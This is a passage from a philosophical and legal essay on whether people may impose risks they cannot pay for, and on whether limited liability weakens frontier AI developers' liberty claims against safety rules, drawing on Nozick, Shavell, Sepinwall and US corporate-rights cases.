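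The opposite policy would forbid every boundary crossing the victim had not agreed to in advance. People would live in fear of punishment for accidents, however careful they were (p. 71). Some useful acts would also disappear, because identifying the victim beforehand can be impossible or cost more than the act is worth (pp. 71–73). Nozick concludes that people may do some things without consent if they compensate the victim afterwards, but admits that he has no precise principle for deciding which things.

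Risk poses a problem for the natural-rights tradition. In that tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so its defenders can't dismiss a risk just because the expected loss is small. Yet if every small chance of harm violates someone's rights, hardly anything is allowed. Nozick sees no principled place to draw the line (pp. 74–75). He lists three ways to treat a risky act: ban it, allow it if the actor compensates those she harms, or allow it if she compensates everyone she puts at risk (pp. 75–76). The third seems fairest to him, but calculating and making all the payments would be enormously expensive.

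### People without the money

Paying those who are harmed is cheaper, but some people have neither the money nor the insurance to do so. Nozick (p. 78) argues that a society that banned every act whose risks the actor couldn't cover would not be very free, and that many of the banned acts would have harmed nobody. But he also asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?"

He answers that people may forbid a risky act to protect themselves if they compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example is a driver with epilepsy who might never hurt anyone. In a society that depends on cars, a driving ban would force him to pay for taxis or a chauffeur, and the people whom the ban makes safer should compensate him for that expense (pp. 78–82).

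People who prohibit a dangerous activity owe no compensation to someone who plays Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very dangerous process (p. 79). Almost everyone drives, so a person who is forbidden to drive is worse off than normal, but the manufacturer loses only his most profitable option and can still earn a living in other ways (pp. 82–83).

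The compensation covers only the driver's disadvantage, not whatever he could have demanded for staying off the road. Nozick compares such a demand to blackmail, because the people who paid the driver would be no better off than if he had never existed (pp. 84–86). The duty to compensate also discourages excessive caution. People who value their extra safety at less than the compensation they would owe will not be willing to pay it, and they should not impose the ban (p. 83).

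Nozick was "not completely comfortable" with his principle, which he had left unfinished (p. 87). Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argued that Nozick's treatment of risky acts was radically mistaken. The principle was also a step in Nozick's argument for the minimal state, and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this argument fails at every step. The case against imposing risks one cannot pay for should therefore not depend on Nozick alone.

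### Do property rights forbid nearly everything?

People often use natural rights to argue against regulation. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that natural-rights theories look very different when applied to pollution. If stealing a penny from a neighbour violates her rights, it is hard to see why blowing soot into her house does not. Even Nozick, who counts lungs among the property that pollution affects, accepts that banning all pollution would "exclude too much" (p. 79). McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, reports Railton's view that natural-rights theories may be unable to account adequately for risk.

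A right not to be put at risk seems to rule out all ordinary activity, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions. One counts a risk as a violation only above some threshold. Under the other, people may sometimes infringe the right but then owe compensation.

McCarthy prefers the second. If a man will die without some medicine and takes it from a neighbour who is away, he does nothing wrong, but he still has to compensate her. McCarthy infers that he infringed a right of hers and was allowed to (pp. 208–209). In the same way, everyone has a right against being put at risk, but others may infringe it if enough good comes of it. The amount of good needed rises with the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. A Sunday drive that gives someone a one in a million chance of dying needs very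 little to justify it, but no amount of good would justify some risks (p. 211).

He rejects the threshold because it ignores small risks to large numbers of people. In his example, Smith can save money by dumping a chemical in either a pond or a river. Using the pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, while using the river would give each of a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance (pp. 213–214). If the threshold were between those two figures, only dumping in the pond would infringe anyone's rights, even though dumping in the river would cause one death on average and dumping in the pond far less than one.

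### Risks that others do not impose in return

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argues that people should bear the risks they all impose on one another, but can claim compensation for injuries from risks greater than, and different in kind from, those they impose in return (p. 542). Two pilots flying near each other create similar risks, so each is liable for a collision only if he was negligent. But a pilot who crashes into a house is liable even if he was careful, because the people inside posed no danger to him (p. 548).

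The principle behind this is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Fletcher does not think this right allows people at risk to stop the activity, since society may need some people to bear more risk than others, but he calls compensation a "surrogate" for the security they lose (p. 550). That surrogate has to exist, and someone who takes away her neighbours' security and can't pay for the harm has given them nothing in its place. Fletcher doesn't draw this conclusion, but his account supports it.

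His rule leaves out how easily each side could have avoided the harm and who benefits from the activity, both of which seem relevant to fairness. Fletcher (1986) later described it as Kantian, in contrast to a utilitarian rule under which victims bear their own losses from any risk that does more good than harm overall. A utilitarian might therefore let someone impose a risk she couldn't pay for if the benefits to society were large enough.

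### What a promise to pay is worth

McCarthy explains more clearly what goes wrong when someone can't pay. One can compensate a person for bearing a risk either by paying her at once or by guaranteeing to pay for the harm if it happens. If she cares only about the average outcome, $10 now makes up for a one in ten chance of losing $100, and so does a guarantee of $100 if the loss occurs (p. 220).

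He thinks the promise is usually the better method. If the risk is one in 10,000, paying at once means making about 10,000 payments for every one that the promise would require. A reliable promise also covers the risk whatever its probability, so nobody needs to know that probability (p. 222).

All this assumes that the person who promises compensation can pay it. Suppose a woman with $50,000 exposes her neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1m of harm. The neighbour's expected loss is $1,000, but the promise is worth only $50 on average, because the woman can pay at most $50,000. The neighbour therefore bears $950 of uncompensated expected loss from the day the risk begins, even if the harm never happens.

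McCarthy would choose between the two methods mainly by which is easier to comply with. For the woman with $50,000, paying in advance is easier, because she can afford $1,000 now but could never pay $1m. In practice she would probably buy insurance.

Philosophers who reject natural rights can reach a similar result. Endörfer works within contractualism, which judges rules by whether people could reasonably reject them, and defends a principle similar to one of Yunmeng Cai's. Under Cai's principle, anyone who imposes a risk must guarantee victims enough compensation to reasonably reduce their harm.

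### Four people who might not be able to pay

These arguments suggest an ability-to-pay condition, under which nobody may impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it unless the victims could actually collect compensation. The four invented cases below test this condition.

| | Harm in a bad accident | What victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| A poor driver without insurance | $500,000 | $5,000 |
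| A poor driver with insurance | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A company with few assets whose owner has $50m elsewhere | $20m | $100,000 |
| A research group with no assets | 10 million deaths | 0 |

The uninsured driver fails the condition. But driving is a normal part of life, so on Nozick's view the people who want her off the road owe her compensation. If being unable to drive would cost her $4,000 a year and insurance costs $1,200, the cheapest remedy is to help her pay the premium, which would put her in the second driver's position. Other drivers pay for their own insurance, so she can arguably claim only the part she can't afford.

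The insured driver has no more money of her own than the uninsured one and may drive no better. But she meets the condition, because it depends on the provision someone has made for victims, not on wealth. Carrying the legal minimum of insurance is not always enough, as Walkovszky found.

The wealthy owner stores explosives through a company that he deliberately keeps almost without assets. He has enough money to pay, but the victims can't reach it, so the activity fails the condition, as the uninsured driver's does. His claim to compensation for a ban is much weaker than the driver's. He could continue by guaranteeing the company's debts or buying insurance, and if he would rather stop than do either, he has lost a profitable option, like Nozick's manufacturer. The same would be true if he had moved his savings abroad, like the surgeon in White's example.

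The research group, which works on dangerous viruses, has no shareholders and makes no profit, so limited liability isn't protecting anyone's fortune. Yet the group falls furthest short of the condition. If the possible harm were $20m, a government or charity that valued the work could promise to pay, but no donor could make that promise for 10 million deaths. Nozick suggests a similar test for pollution, based on whether those who benefit from an activity would pay enough to compensate those it harms, with donations making up any gap (p. 79). The group's best defence is that its research might prevent even more deaths among the people it endangers.

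### Does the condition favour the rich?

If people may impose risks only when they can pay for the harm that might result, a billionaire can meet the condition from his bank account, while a poor person has to find an insurer. The condition therefore seems to let the rich buy permission to endanger people. But dropping it would not obviously help the poor, because the victims of uninsured drivers and badly run factories are often poor themselves. Helping poor people pay for insurance would remove much of the unfairness to those who need to do something risky.

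Requiring companies to be able to pay for the harm they cause would leave another unfairness in place. Courts award less for harm to people who earn little, so a company that could pay every claim would still save money by putting its plant in a poor district. Ability to pay is therefore at most one requirement among several.

### When the harm is death

Money can't compensate the dead, but a rich person's ability to pay may still affect whether she is allowed to risk killing someone. Nozick suggests that if the person responsible for a death must pay the victim's estate, people could sell the right to that payment while they are alive (p. 77). Someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying could sell a $13m claim for up to $130 and spend the money. Nozick admits that this doesn't fully compensate those who do die, but people might find it reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

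The scheme depends on someone being able to pay, because nobody would give $130 for a claim against someone who is bankrupt. It also doesn't help a small child, who can't sell anything. And paying doesn't always make it permissible to impose a risk. In McCarthy's example, a man enjoys playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. The risk is the same as that from his Sunday drive, but many people would say he may not do it (p. 211), and they would hardly change their minds if he were rich. McCarthy thinks they are responding to the man's intentions, while Nozick thinks the game is not valuable enough (p. 74).

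Even a person who can pay for the harm may lack permission to impose a deadly risk. Some deadly risks must be permissible, or nobody would be allowed to drive. Most people accept the dangers of traffic because they impose similar dangers on others and benefit from travel. These reasons are much weaker when a few people impose a risk on everyone else.

Suppose the research group has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Each person on Earth then has about a 1 in 8 million chance of dying from it each year, which is much smaller than the risk the Sunday driver imposes on Jones. But the average toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so the small risk to each person is a poor excuse.

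If a life is valued at $13m, compensating each person for the risk would take about $1.60 a year, or $13bn a year for everyone. That is far more than the group has, but a very rich company could pay it. Would paying in advance make it acceptable for the company to risk a harm that nobody could pay for afterwards?

Paying people for the risk would be better than not paying them, and Trout's proposed fee on training runs works in much the same way. But the company would need to know the probability. If it assumed 1 in 10,000 and the true figure were 1 in 100, everyone would have received a hundredth of what they were due. The company would also be setting the price itself, for people who might have refused. And the figure of $13m a life is meant for small risks to individuals, so it may badly understate the loss when a whole community dies together.

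### A reason that applies to everyone

There is still a reason to restrict serious risks when nobody could compensate for the resulting harm. People who impose such risks use their freedom in a way that leaves others to bear the harm. They need some further justification, such as the consent of those at risk, their imposing similar risks in return, or benefits that outweigh the danger. People who impose the risks are poorly placed to judge the benefits because they usually gain the most.

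This reason applies equally to a company, a charity and a billionaire acting in her own name, so Kinsella could accept it and still insist that the law gives shareholders no privilege.

It does not justify every restriction. McCarthy allows others to use force against someone who is wrongly putting people at risk, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate to the risk, and he applies almost the same test to punishment by governments (pp. 216–217). If compulsory insurance would cover the harm, a government has less reason to ban the activity. Nobody could cover the harm from a pandemic that kills 10 million people, so the remaining options are to make it less likely or to forbid the activity.

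## How a subsidy might weaken a firm's liberty claims

The case against imposing risks that nobody can pay for applies to anyone, with or without limited liability. The critic's fifth step applies specifically to companies. It says that owners whom the law relieves of liability have a weaker claim to be left alone than someone who is liable for all the harm she causes. Even if limited liability is a subsidy, this conclusion does not follow automatically. A farmer who receives a subsidy, for example, does not lose her right to go to church. The critic has to explain how relief from liability weakens the claim, and there are at least four ways to try.

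### What a full claim would be

Someone with a full liberty claim against safety rules starts from a presumption of freedom. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, compares this to the presumption of innocence, under which the accused need not prove she deserves to stay free. It adds that the presumption of freedom does not let people do as they please regardless of the effect on others.

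The presumption determines who has to justify a rule. A full claim also requires a strong justification, and the fifth step changes only how strong it has to be. Suppose a regulator wants to require the $300m precautions from the earlier example but isn't sure they work. It sees a 70 per cent chance that they would prevent $500m of expected harm a year and a 30 per cent chance that they would prevent none. On average they would prevent $350m, a little more than they cost. That is enough to justify the requirement if the firm's claim is weak. If the firm has a full claim, the state might have to show that the precautions almost certainly work, or that they prevent harm worth several times their cost.

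The fifth step matters when the evidence is less than overwhelming but the precautions are not plainly useless, which is probably the case for most proposals about frontier AI. If the evidence were overwhelming, the state could impose the rule on anyone, and if the precautions were plainly useless, it could not impose it at all.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone has a full claim of this kind. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012) argue that different liberties deserve presumptions of different strength, so a modest public health measure need not always meet a heavy burden of justification. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* criticizes the best-known recent defence of a general presumption, by the philosopher Gerald Gaus. It concludes that his main thought experiment shows only the trivial point that liberty wins when it is the only concern. If these critics are right, developers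 had no full claim to lose. The four arguments below assume that developers had a full claim and address how limited liability affects it.

### Inconsistency: separate when it owes, united when it claims

1. Owners treat the company as separate from themselves when they decline to pay its victims.
2. The company's liberty claim depends on the owners' freedom to use their own property and pursue their own projects.
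3. Owners may not treat the company as separate when it owes money and as an extension of themselves when it claims rights.
4. So owners who keep limited liability cannot lend the company their own liberty claim.

In *Corporate Personhood and the Putative First Amendment Right to Discriminate*, Greenfield and Rubens (2021) discuss businesses that wanted exemptions from anti-discrimination laws because of a dominant shareholder's religious beliefs. They object that such a shareholder treats the corporate veil as a "one-way ratchet", relying on it for protection from the company's debts but disregarding it when he dislikes a rule. They also ask whose beliefs would count, since shareholders disagree, companies issue several classes of shares, and owners sell their shares. Anthropic would face the same question if it called a limit on training runs an attack on its owners' freedom, because its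 founders, its employees and the index funds may want different things.

In *Corporate Piety and Impropriety*, Sepinwall (2015) answers an earlier version of this argument. She points out that the corporate veil is a legal invention, so the law can decide how far it extends. A company can be separate from its owners for debts without being separate for every other purpose.

The blog post *and cf* (2014) quotes Greenfield's view that the separation between owners and their company defines the benefit of limited liability, and is not an extra condition that the state attached to it. On this view, an owner who wants the protection without the separation is asking for something the law never offered. But lawmakers can evidently grant one without the other, as California did until 1931. Sepinwall seems right that nothing in the idea of a company stops owners from having both limited liability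 and rights they exercise through the company.

The inconsistency argument still affects what kind of claim a developer can comfortably make. Greenfield and Rubens accept that companies have some rights of their own. When American newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, their right to do so came from the value of such material to readers and to democracy, and their shareholders' wishes played no part. A developer could similarly point to the patients and scientists its models help. But someone who defends a company by its benefits to the public must also count the danger to the public, while an owner who defends her own freedom can reply that she doesn't have to be useful to anybody.

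Critics also can't consistently treat the owners and the company as one when victims seek money but as separate when the owners assert rights. Sepinwall holds that the people who control a company are morally responsible for its acts even if they took no direct part in them, and that this is a reason to let them assert some of their rights through it. A critic could accept this and add that the responsibility should include paying victims. A founder under controller liability would then have a stronger claim to assert rights through the company than the same founder has now.

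### Exchange: a shield in return for regulation

1. The law relieves shareholders of liability to people who never agreed to relieve them.
2. In return, the company accepts regulation.
3. Someone who takes a benefit on a condition cannot complain when the state enforces the condition.
4. So the company has a weak claim against safety rules.

*Neither Persons nor Associations* (2022) reaches a more sweeping conclusion from a similar starting point. It argues that a corporation owes its existence to privileges that the government grants, and so cannot properly assert constitutional rights against the government. An article in The Washington Times (2014) rejects the exchange argument, denying that limited liability is a privilege. Like Hessen's defence, that answer works for loans but not for torts.

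The second premise is much weaker than the first, because no such exchange took place. Parliament set its 1855 conditions to help people who did business with the company, and nobody promised to obey future safety rules. Today's founders fill in a form and pay a fee. They didn't design limited liability, and many have probably never considered doing without it.

Conditions like this also face a general objection. If a government could attach any condition it liked to a benefit, it could use benefits to make its citizens give up their rights one at a time. People who live in public housing, for example, are still free to criticize the mayor. Similarly, Sepinwall asks why anyone should have to give up running a business according to her religious convictions in exchange for limited liability.

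Her own answer suggests a way to repair the argument. She sees a "rational relationship" between limiting the owners' liability and holding the company liable in their place, because the company is presumably meant to pay for the harm it does. She sees no such relationship between limited liability and the owners' constitutional rights. But when the harm is more than the company can pay, the victims don't get the payment that was supposed to make the owners' protection acceptable. A rule that makes the harm less likely, or ensures that someone can pay for it, directly addresses that failure. The critic can therefore drop the claim about what anyone agreed to and argue instead that limited liability is fair to strangers only if such rules come with it.

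Owners can still do well on those terms. In the worked example, the company earns $400m a year from its dangerous process. If a rule made it spend $300m on precautions, it would also expect to pay $50m in damages, which leaves $50m. Owners rich enough to pay for all the harm, and liable for it, would make nothing, because they would close the process. So even with the rule, they would be $50m a year better off than they would be without limited liability. (Society might prefer the process closed, but that is a separate argument for a stricter rule.)

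Buccola (2023) offers a principle that seems to count against any such terms. He finds an unstated rule of "organizational neutrality" in the American cases on corporate rights, under which entrepreneurs are neither rewarded nor punished for choosing a company over, say, a partnership. A safety rule that applied only to companies would look like a punishment. But partners risk their whole fortunes, so owners who kept a partner's freedom without a partner's liability would be getting a reward. The simplest way to be neutral is to apply the rule to anyone who runs the dangerous activity without being able to pay for the harm it could cause, whatever legal form they use.

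### Scope: risks outside the liberty

1. Nobody has a liberty to impose serious risks on people who have not agreed to them, unless the victims could collect compensation or there is some further justification.
2. A frontier AI developer imposes risks of harm that it could not pay for.
3. So unless it has that further justification, a rule against those risks takes away nothing that the developer was entitled to do.

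The first premise is the ability-to-pay condition, which can be drawn from Nozick and others. If this condition is right, the developer has no liberty claim about the risky activity but keeps its full claim about everything else it does, so its claim is not exactly weaker.

A defender of the developer can object that officials could then deny any activity the presumption of freedom by calling it dangerous. Someone can imagine a way for almost any new technology to cause a catastrophe, and the people the presumption was meant to protect would have to disprove it.

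The reply is that the state still has to show that the risk is real. Comparing the company's assets with the possible damages is easy, but it doesn't show how probable those damages are, and experts disagree widely about that. If the state had to prove a new kind of risk beyond reasonable doubt, as it must prove a murder, it would usually have to wait for the disaster. It would be more sensible to let the state show a smaller probability when the possible harm is greater. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people would hardly concern a legislature, but the same chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million would.

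The argument has an obvious shortcoming as support for the fifth step, because limited liability hardly appears in it. Limited liability matters to the argument only when it is the reason victims can't collect, as with the rich owner who stores explosives through a company with almost no assets.

### Substitution: regulation in place of liability

1. The prospect of paying for harm gives people a reason to be careful, which is part of why the state can leave them free of detailed safety rules.
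2. When the possible harm is far larger than what a company and its owners would lose, that reason is too weak.
3. Safety rules can supply some of the missing care.
4. So such a company has a weaker objection to safety rules than someone whom liability already keeps careful.

The economics behind this comes from Shavell. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that determine which of the two works better:

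- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm;
- whether they might escape being sued for it;
- what each system costs to run.

He concluded that liability should mainly control activities that lead to typical torts, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

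For frontier AI, some of the four factors favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it. Inability to pay strongly favours regulation, which doesn't require injurers to have substantial assets (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours regulation, since the victims of an epidemic might never learn whether a model had helped to start it, or which one. Running costs usually favour liability, because courts are needed only after an accident, while inspectors have to be paid every year. With so few frontier developers, however, inspection would cost little compared with the potential harm.

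Regulation would be a poor complete replacement for liability because regulators don't know enough, a limitation that Shavell (1983) builds into his theory in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The two usually work best together. Suppose a regulator makes the $10bn company take the $300m precautions, which cut the yearly chance of disaster to 0.5 per cent. The company's engineers know of another measure, unknown to the regulator, that would cost $20m a year and cut the chance to 0.25 per cent. The company will still buy it, because it saves $25m a year in expected damages. If a law freed the company from liability once it had obeyed the regulator, the measure would save it nothing.

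I think the company's claim is weaker in a fair sense, even if one holds that its freedom matters as much as before and the state simply has a stronger reason to act. The company has lost one of the best arguments for being left alone. A person with a full claim can ask the state to leave her alone and make her pay if she hurts anyone, which is often a less intrusive way to protect the public. The $10bn company can't make that argument, because it could pay at most $10bn of a $100bn loss.

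Sepinwall raises a harder problem in her discussion of discrimination. If a company has no right to discriminate, she says, limited liability can't be the reason, because a sole trader has no such right either. A critic of frontier AI could face the same objection, because if it is wrong to risk a pandemic, it is wrong for everyone, with or without limited liability. But limited liability can make a dangerous activity more dangerous, whereas it doesn't make discrimination any worse. The substitution argument is the only one of the four that explains why a subsidy should matter to a claim about safety.

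The subsidy should matter less for smaller disasters. The owners of a developer worth $1.4tn may already have nearly as strong an incentive as they should to prevent a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The argument would therefore strengthen the state's case only a little for accidents of that size, but a great deal for accidents that kill 10 million.

### Only rules that deal with the shifted risk

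If limited liability weakens a developer's liberty claim, it does so because strangers bear part of the loss from the developer's accidents. A rule about which political opinions its chatbot may express does not change how much of that loss they bear. A government would therefore be wrong to argue that limited liability also weakens the developer's objection to such a rule.

The argument therefore needs a connection requirement, under which limited liability weakens a firm's liberty claim only against rules that make the harm it shifts to others less likely or smaller, or make compensation more likely. Compulsory insurance and minimum capital requirements increase what victims can collect. Testing a model before release makes a disaster less likely. Halting training does too, but it costs the developer much more.

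A subsidy can weaken a company's claim against a rule only if the rule targets harm that the company would leave others to pay for. If a rule concerned only chatbots that give bad tax advice, the imaginary developer with $100bn left for victims could pay for every mistake, so its claim against that rule would be as strong as a sole trader's. The amount left unpaid also matters. In the worked example, Seon's accident left $85,000 unpaid, which is a good reason to make taxi companies buy more insurance but a poor reason to ban taxis.

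The scope and substitution arguments lead to this requirement on their own, because both are about the risk itself. The exchange argument leads to it once the critic stops relying on history and asks what terms would be fair. The inconsistency argument does not lead to it, which is a reason to give that argument less weight. If owners forfeited their rights by keeping the company separate, they would lose their claim against a rule about political opinions as well as against a rule about testing.

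Some laws that compel or forbid speech pass the test. A law requiring a developer to publish its safety tests, or one forbidding it to publish instructions for a virus, could prevent harm that the developer couldn't pay for. But passing the test removes only the extra protection that a full claim against safety rules would give. Powers and colleagues' point that presumptions differ in strength applies here, because freedom of speech may have a stronger presumption of its own, which limited liability doesn't weaken.

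### Newspapers, charities and researchers

Most newspapers are companies with limited liability, so an argument that denied rights to all such companies would deny them to most of the press. Under the connection requirement, a newspaper keeps its claim against censorship, because its owners' limited liability is unrelated to what it prints about the government. But a small newspaper might ruin someone's reputation and be unable to pay damages, and compulsory libel insurance would cover that loss. The critic therefore has to accept that the newspaper's claim against compulsory insurance is somewhat weaker. One can still oppose the rule, because insurers might refuse to cover a paper that annoys powerful people.

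Charities are in a similar position. A charity that runs a clinic may be unable to compensate an injured patient, so it has weak grounds for objecting to a requirement to carry insurance. It can still object as strongly as anyone to a rule about its beliefs. Greenfield and Rubens would give membership organisations a stronger claim than companies to speak for the people in them, because these groups exist to represent their members.

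Limited liability may weaken a firm's liberty claims even though its owners did not design it. Someone who buys a house may find that its drain has always emptied onto a neighbour's field. She did nothing wrong by buying the house, but she has a weaker objection to a rule requiring her to move the drain than to one about the colour of her door.

The people who work at a developer have their own liberties, and most of them didn't choose its legal form either. Greenfield and Rubens distinguish what a person may claim as a shareholder from what she may claim as an employee or manager. A researcher who wants to publish a proof or criticize a policy is using her own freedom, and the company's limited liability is no reason to restrict it. That freedom doesn't extend to the company's computers. If a regulator stops a training run that costs billions of dollars, she loses interesting work and perhaps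 her job. The regulator should take that loss seriously, but she had no right to have her employer continue the project. If she could release a dangerous model by herself, the scope argument would apply to her as well.

### Four developers

The arguments are easier to tell apart when the developer is unusual. The table shows which arguments still weaken four imaginary developers' claims against connected rules.

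| | Inconsistency | Exchange | Scope | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who waive limited liability | No | No | For harm they can't pay for | For harm far beyond their wealth |
| A fully insured developer | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | For care the insurer can't check |
| A non-profit laboratory without shareholders | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| A company lobbying for a liability shield | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

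In the first case, the owners of the $10bn company have another $50bn and sign a binding promise to pay its victims. They can fairly present the company's freedom as their own, and they have given back the benefit that the exchange argument relies on. The victims of a $100bn disaster would still be $40bn short, so the scope argument still applies to that part. The substitution argument is much weaker at this scale, because the owners now have enough at stake to buy the precautions. If the possible harm ran to trillions, it would be almost as strong as before. The promise also has to bind whoever buys the shares later, or the owners could escape it by selling.

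Full insurance does more, because if the second developer has $100bn of cover for a $100bn disaster, the victims get their money and limited liability doesn't protect the owners from anything, as long as the policy pays. One could still accuse the owners of inconsistency, but the inconsistency would leave nobody worse off. The scope argument would then rest only on the fact that money can't compensate the dead. The substitution argument would depend on whether the insurer can check the developer's precautions and price them into the premium. If it can, a rule requiring those precautions would add nothing; otherwise, the state has a reason to inspect. Such cover is realistic for a $20bn accident but not for a pandemic.

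The non-profit laboratory has no shareholders who could be accused of using the company to avoid liability. (The OpenAI Foundation doesn't count, because it is itself a shareholder with limited liability.) The laboratory may enjoy tax exemptions, but these don't shift the risk of an accident to strangers, so the exchange argument barely applies. Yet a laboratory with $1m in the bank and a model that could help someone start an epidemic has almost nothing to lose in court. Neither Shavell's model nor the scope argument depends on a firm having shareholders. A critic who relied only on the first two arguments would have to give this laboratory more freedom than OpenAI to run the same risk, which seems wrong.

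The company in the last case already has limited liability and wants a law like Illinois's SB 3444, which would have cancelled some of a developer's own debts to victims. Sepinwall gives a reason to object to this combination. She thinks it might be unfair for the law to limit the owners' liability and also excuse the company from paying for a wrong because payment would reduce its value, since this would protect the owners' wealth twice. Such a law would also undo the best reply to the substitution argument, because a company can't ask the state to rely on lawsuits instead of rules while asking the legislature to stop the lawsuits.

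Asking for a law doesn't shift any risk, however, and the connection requirement protects the lobbying. The developer's claim becomes weaker when the legislature passes the shield. If the legislature grants it on condition that the developer tests its models and accepts inspections, the two will have made a real exchange of the kind assumed in the second argument, and the developer will have very little ground for objecting to the inspections.

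## Limited liability in court disputes over corporate rights and AI regulation

American judges considered arguments like the critic's long before frontier AI models existed, in cases about election spending, religion and business records. They have usually rejected the claim that a company gives up its rights in return for limited liability. These rulings have limited importance for AI safety because American law gives businesses only a weak claim against most safety rules anyway.

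### Election spending

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money to influence most referendums. Justice Rehnquist wrote in dissent that states give companies limited liability and potentially perpetual life to make them more efficient in business, and that a legislature could reasonably think the same advantages were dangerous in politics.

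A majority took a similar view in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). Michigan prohibited companies from using their general funds to support or oppose candidates for state office, though they could set up a separate political fund and ask people connected with the company to contribute. The Chamber, a non-profit company, wanted to buy a newspaper advertisement for a candidate. Justice Marshall listed limited liability among the "special advantages" that help companies attract capital. He reasoned that a company's wealth therefore reflects its success in business and is little evidence of public support for its political ideas. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

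In his dissent, Justice Scalia described limited liability as protecting the owners' personal fortunes, and accepted that no state has to grant it. But he pointed out that governments also give people tax breaks, contracts and jobs. He thought it "rudimentary" that governments could not require recipients to give up First Amendment rights, such as freedom of speech, in return.

Scalia's view prevailed twenty years later, in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United, a non-profit company, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred it from paying to do so. The Court overruled *Austin* by five votes to four, and Justice Kennedy quoted Scalia's sentence about what a state may demand in return for special advantages. Kennedy added that most newspapers and broadcasters are companies too, so the reasoning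 in *Austin* would allow a legislature to restrict their speech.

Justice Stevens, who wrote the main dissent, also listed limited liability among the differences between companies and people. But he did not claim that companies had traded away their right to speak. In a footnote, he said his analysis did not depend on whether a company is a grant from the state or, as Easterbrook and Fischel describe it, a web of contracts. He thought it enough that companies can gather great wealth and have to use politics to increase their profits. He also asked who is speaking when a company endorses a candidate, since its customers, employees and most of its shareholders have probably had no say.

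This dispute was about how limited liability helps a company raise money. The critic of AI companies is concerned that limited liability leaves victims unpaid, and an election advertisement does not create more of these victims. A ban on such advertisements would therefore also fail the connection requirement. *Citizens United* rules out the argument that a company gives up its speech rights in general by accepting limited liability, but it has little bearing on a rule requiring a developer to insure against a disaster.

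### The owners' religion and the company's records

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the Green family, the sole owners of Hobby Lobby, wanted the company to share their religious rights. Hobby Lobby was a chain of craft shops with about 13,000 employees. Federal rules required its health plan to cover contraceptives, and the Greens objected to four that they believed could end a human life after conception. They relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which requires the federal government to have a very strong reason for placing a substantial burden on a person's religious practice.

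A group of corporate and criminal law professors made a legal version of the inconsistency argument against them in a brief to the Court. The professors said that shareholders avoid the company's debts because they are legally separate from it, so they should not be able to pass their religious beliefs through to it.

The Court ruled five to four for the Greens. Justice Alito reasoned that people use companies to achieve their own ends, and that the law gives companies rights to protect those people. He also objected that the government's position would make religious shopkeepers choose between keeping the right to sue over burdens on their religion and forming a company to get the same advantages as their competitors. He saw no sign in the statute that Congress wanted this. He added that state company law already had ways to settle religious disagreements among owners.

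Alito's answer shows that a legislature may treat a company as separate from its owners for debts but let them share religious rights, which is also Sepinwall's view. It does not explain why this is fair to the company's creditors, a point Justice Ginsburg pressed in her dissent. She wrote that a person who incorporates a business escapes personal responsibility for its obligations, and that one might ask why the separation should hold "only when it serves the interest of ...". Only Justice Sotomayor joined this part of the dissent. Justices Breyer and Kagan would have ruled against Hobby Lobby without deciding whether for-profit companies could bring such claims.

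A version of the exchange argument succeeded in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A witness tried to keep his company's documents from a grand jury, arguing that they might incriminate the company. The Court replied that a company is a creature of the state with special privileges, and that the state may investigate how it has used them. A frontier developer likewise cannot withhold test records from investigators by claiming a right against self-incrimination. But the rule does not depend on limited liability. In *Bellis v. United States* (1974), the Court applied it to the records of a three-partner law firm, although partners are personally liable for their firm's debts.

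### What a government may ask for in return

The general doctrine about conditions on public benefits is more useful to the critic than *Austin* was. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), Congress offered money to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. Some feared the policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes, whom they needed to reach. The Court struck down the condition as it applied to them, by six votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a government can decide what its money pays for, but can't use the money to control what the recipient says outside the programme. Scalia, dissenting, thought Congress was only choosing partners who shared its aims.

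The same groups then asked the Court to extend the ruling to their foreign affiliates, and lost by five votes to three in 2020. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that foreign organisations working abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that the affiliates could not rely on the American groups' rights because they were separately incorporated, with their own legal rights and duties. So the Court does sometimes hold people to the legal separateness of the organisations they work through, as Ginsburg had wanted it to do with the Greens.

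Two Supreme Court cases about building permits show how closely a permit condition has to match the harm it is meant to address. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beachfront bungalow with a larger house. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their part of the beach. It said the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a right to walk behind the house does nothing for someone looking from the road. The Court struck down the condition because it lacked an "essential nexus" with the harm.

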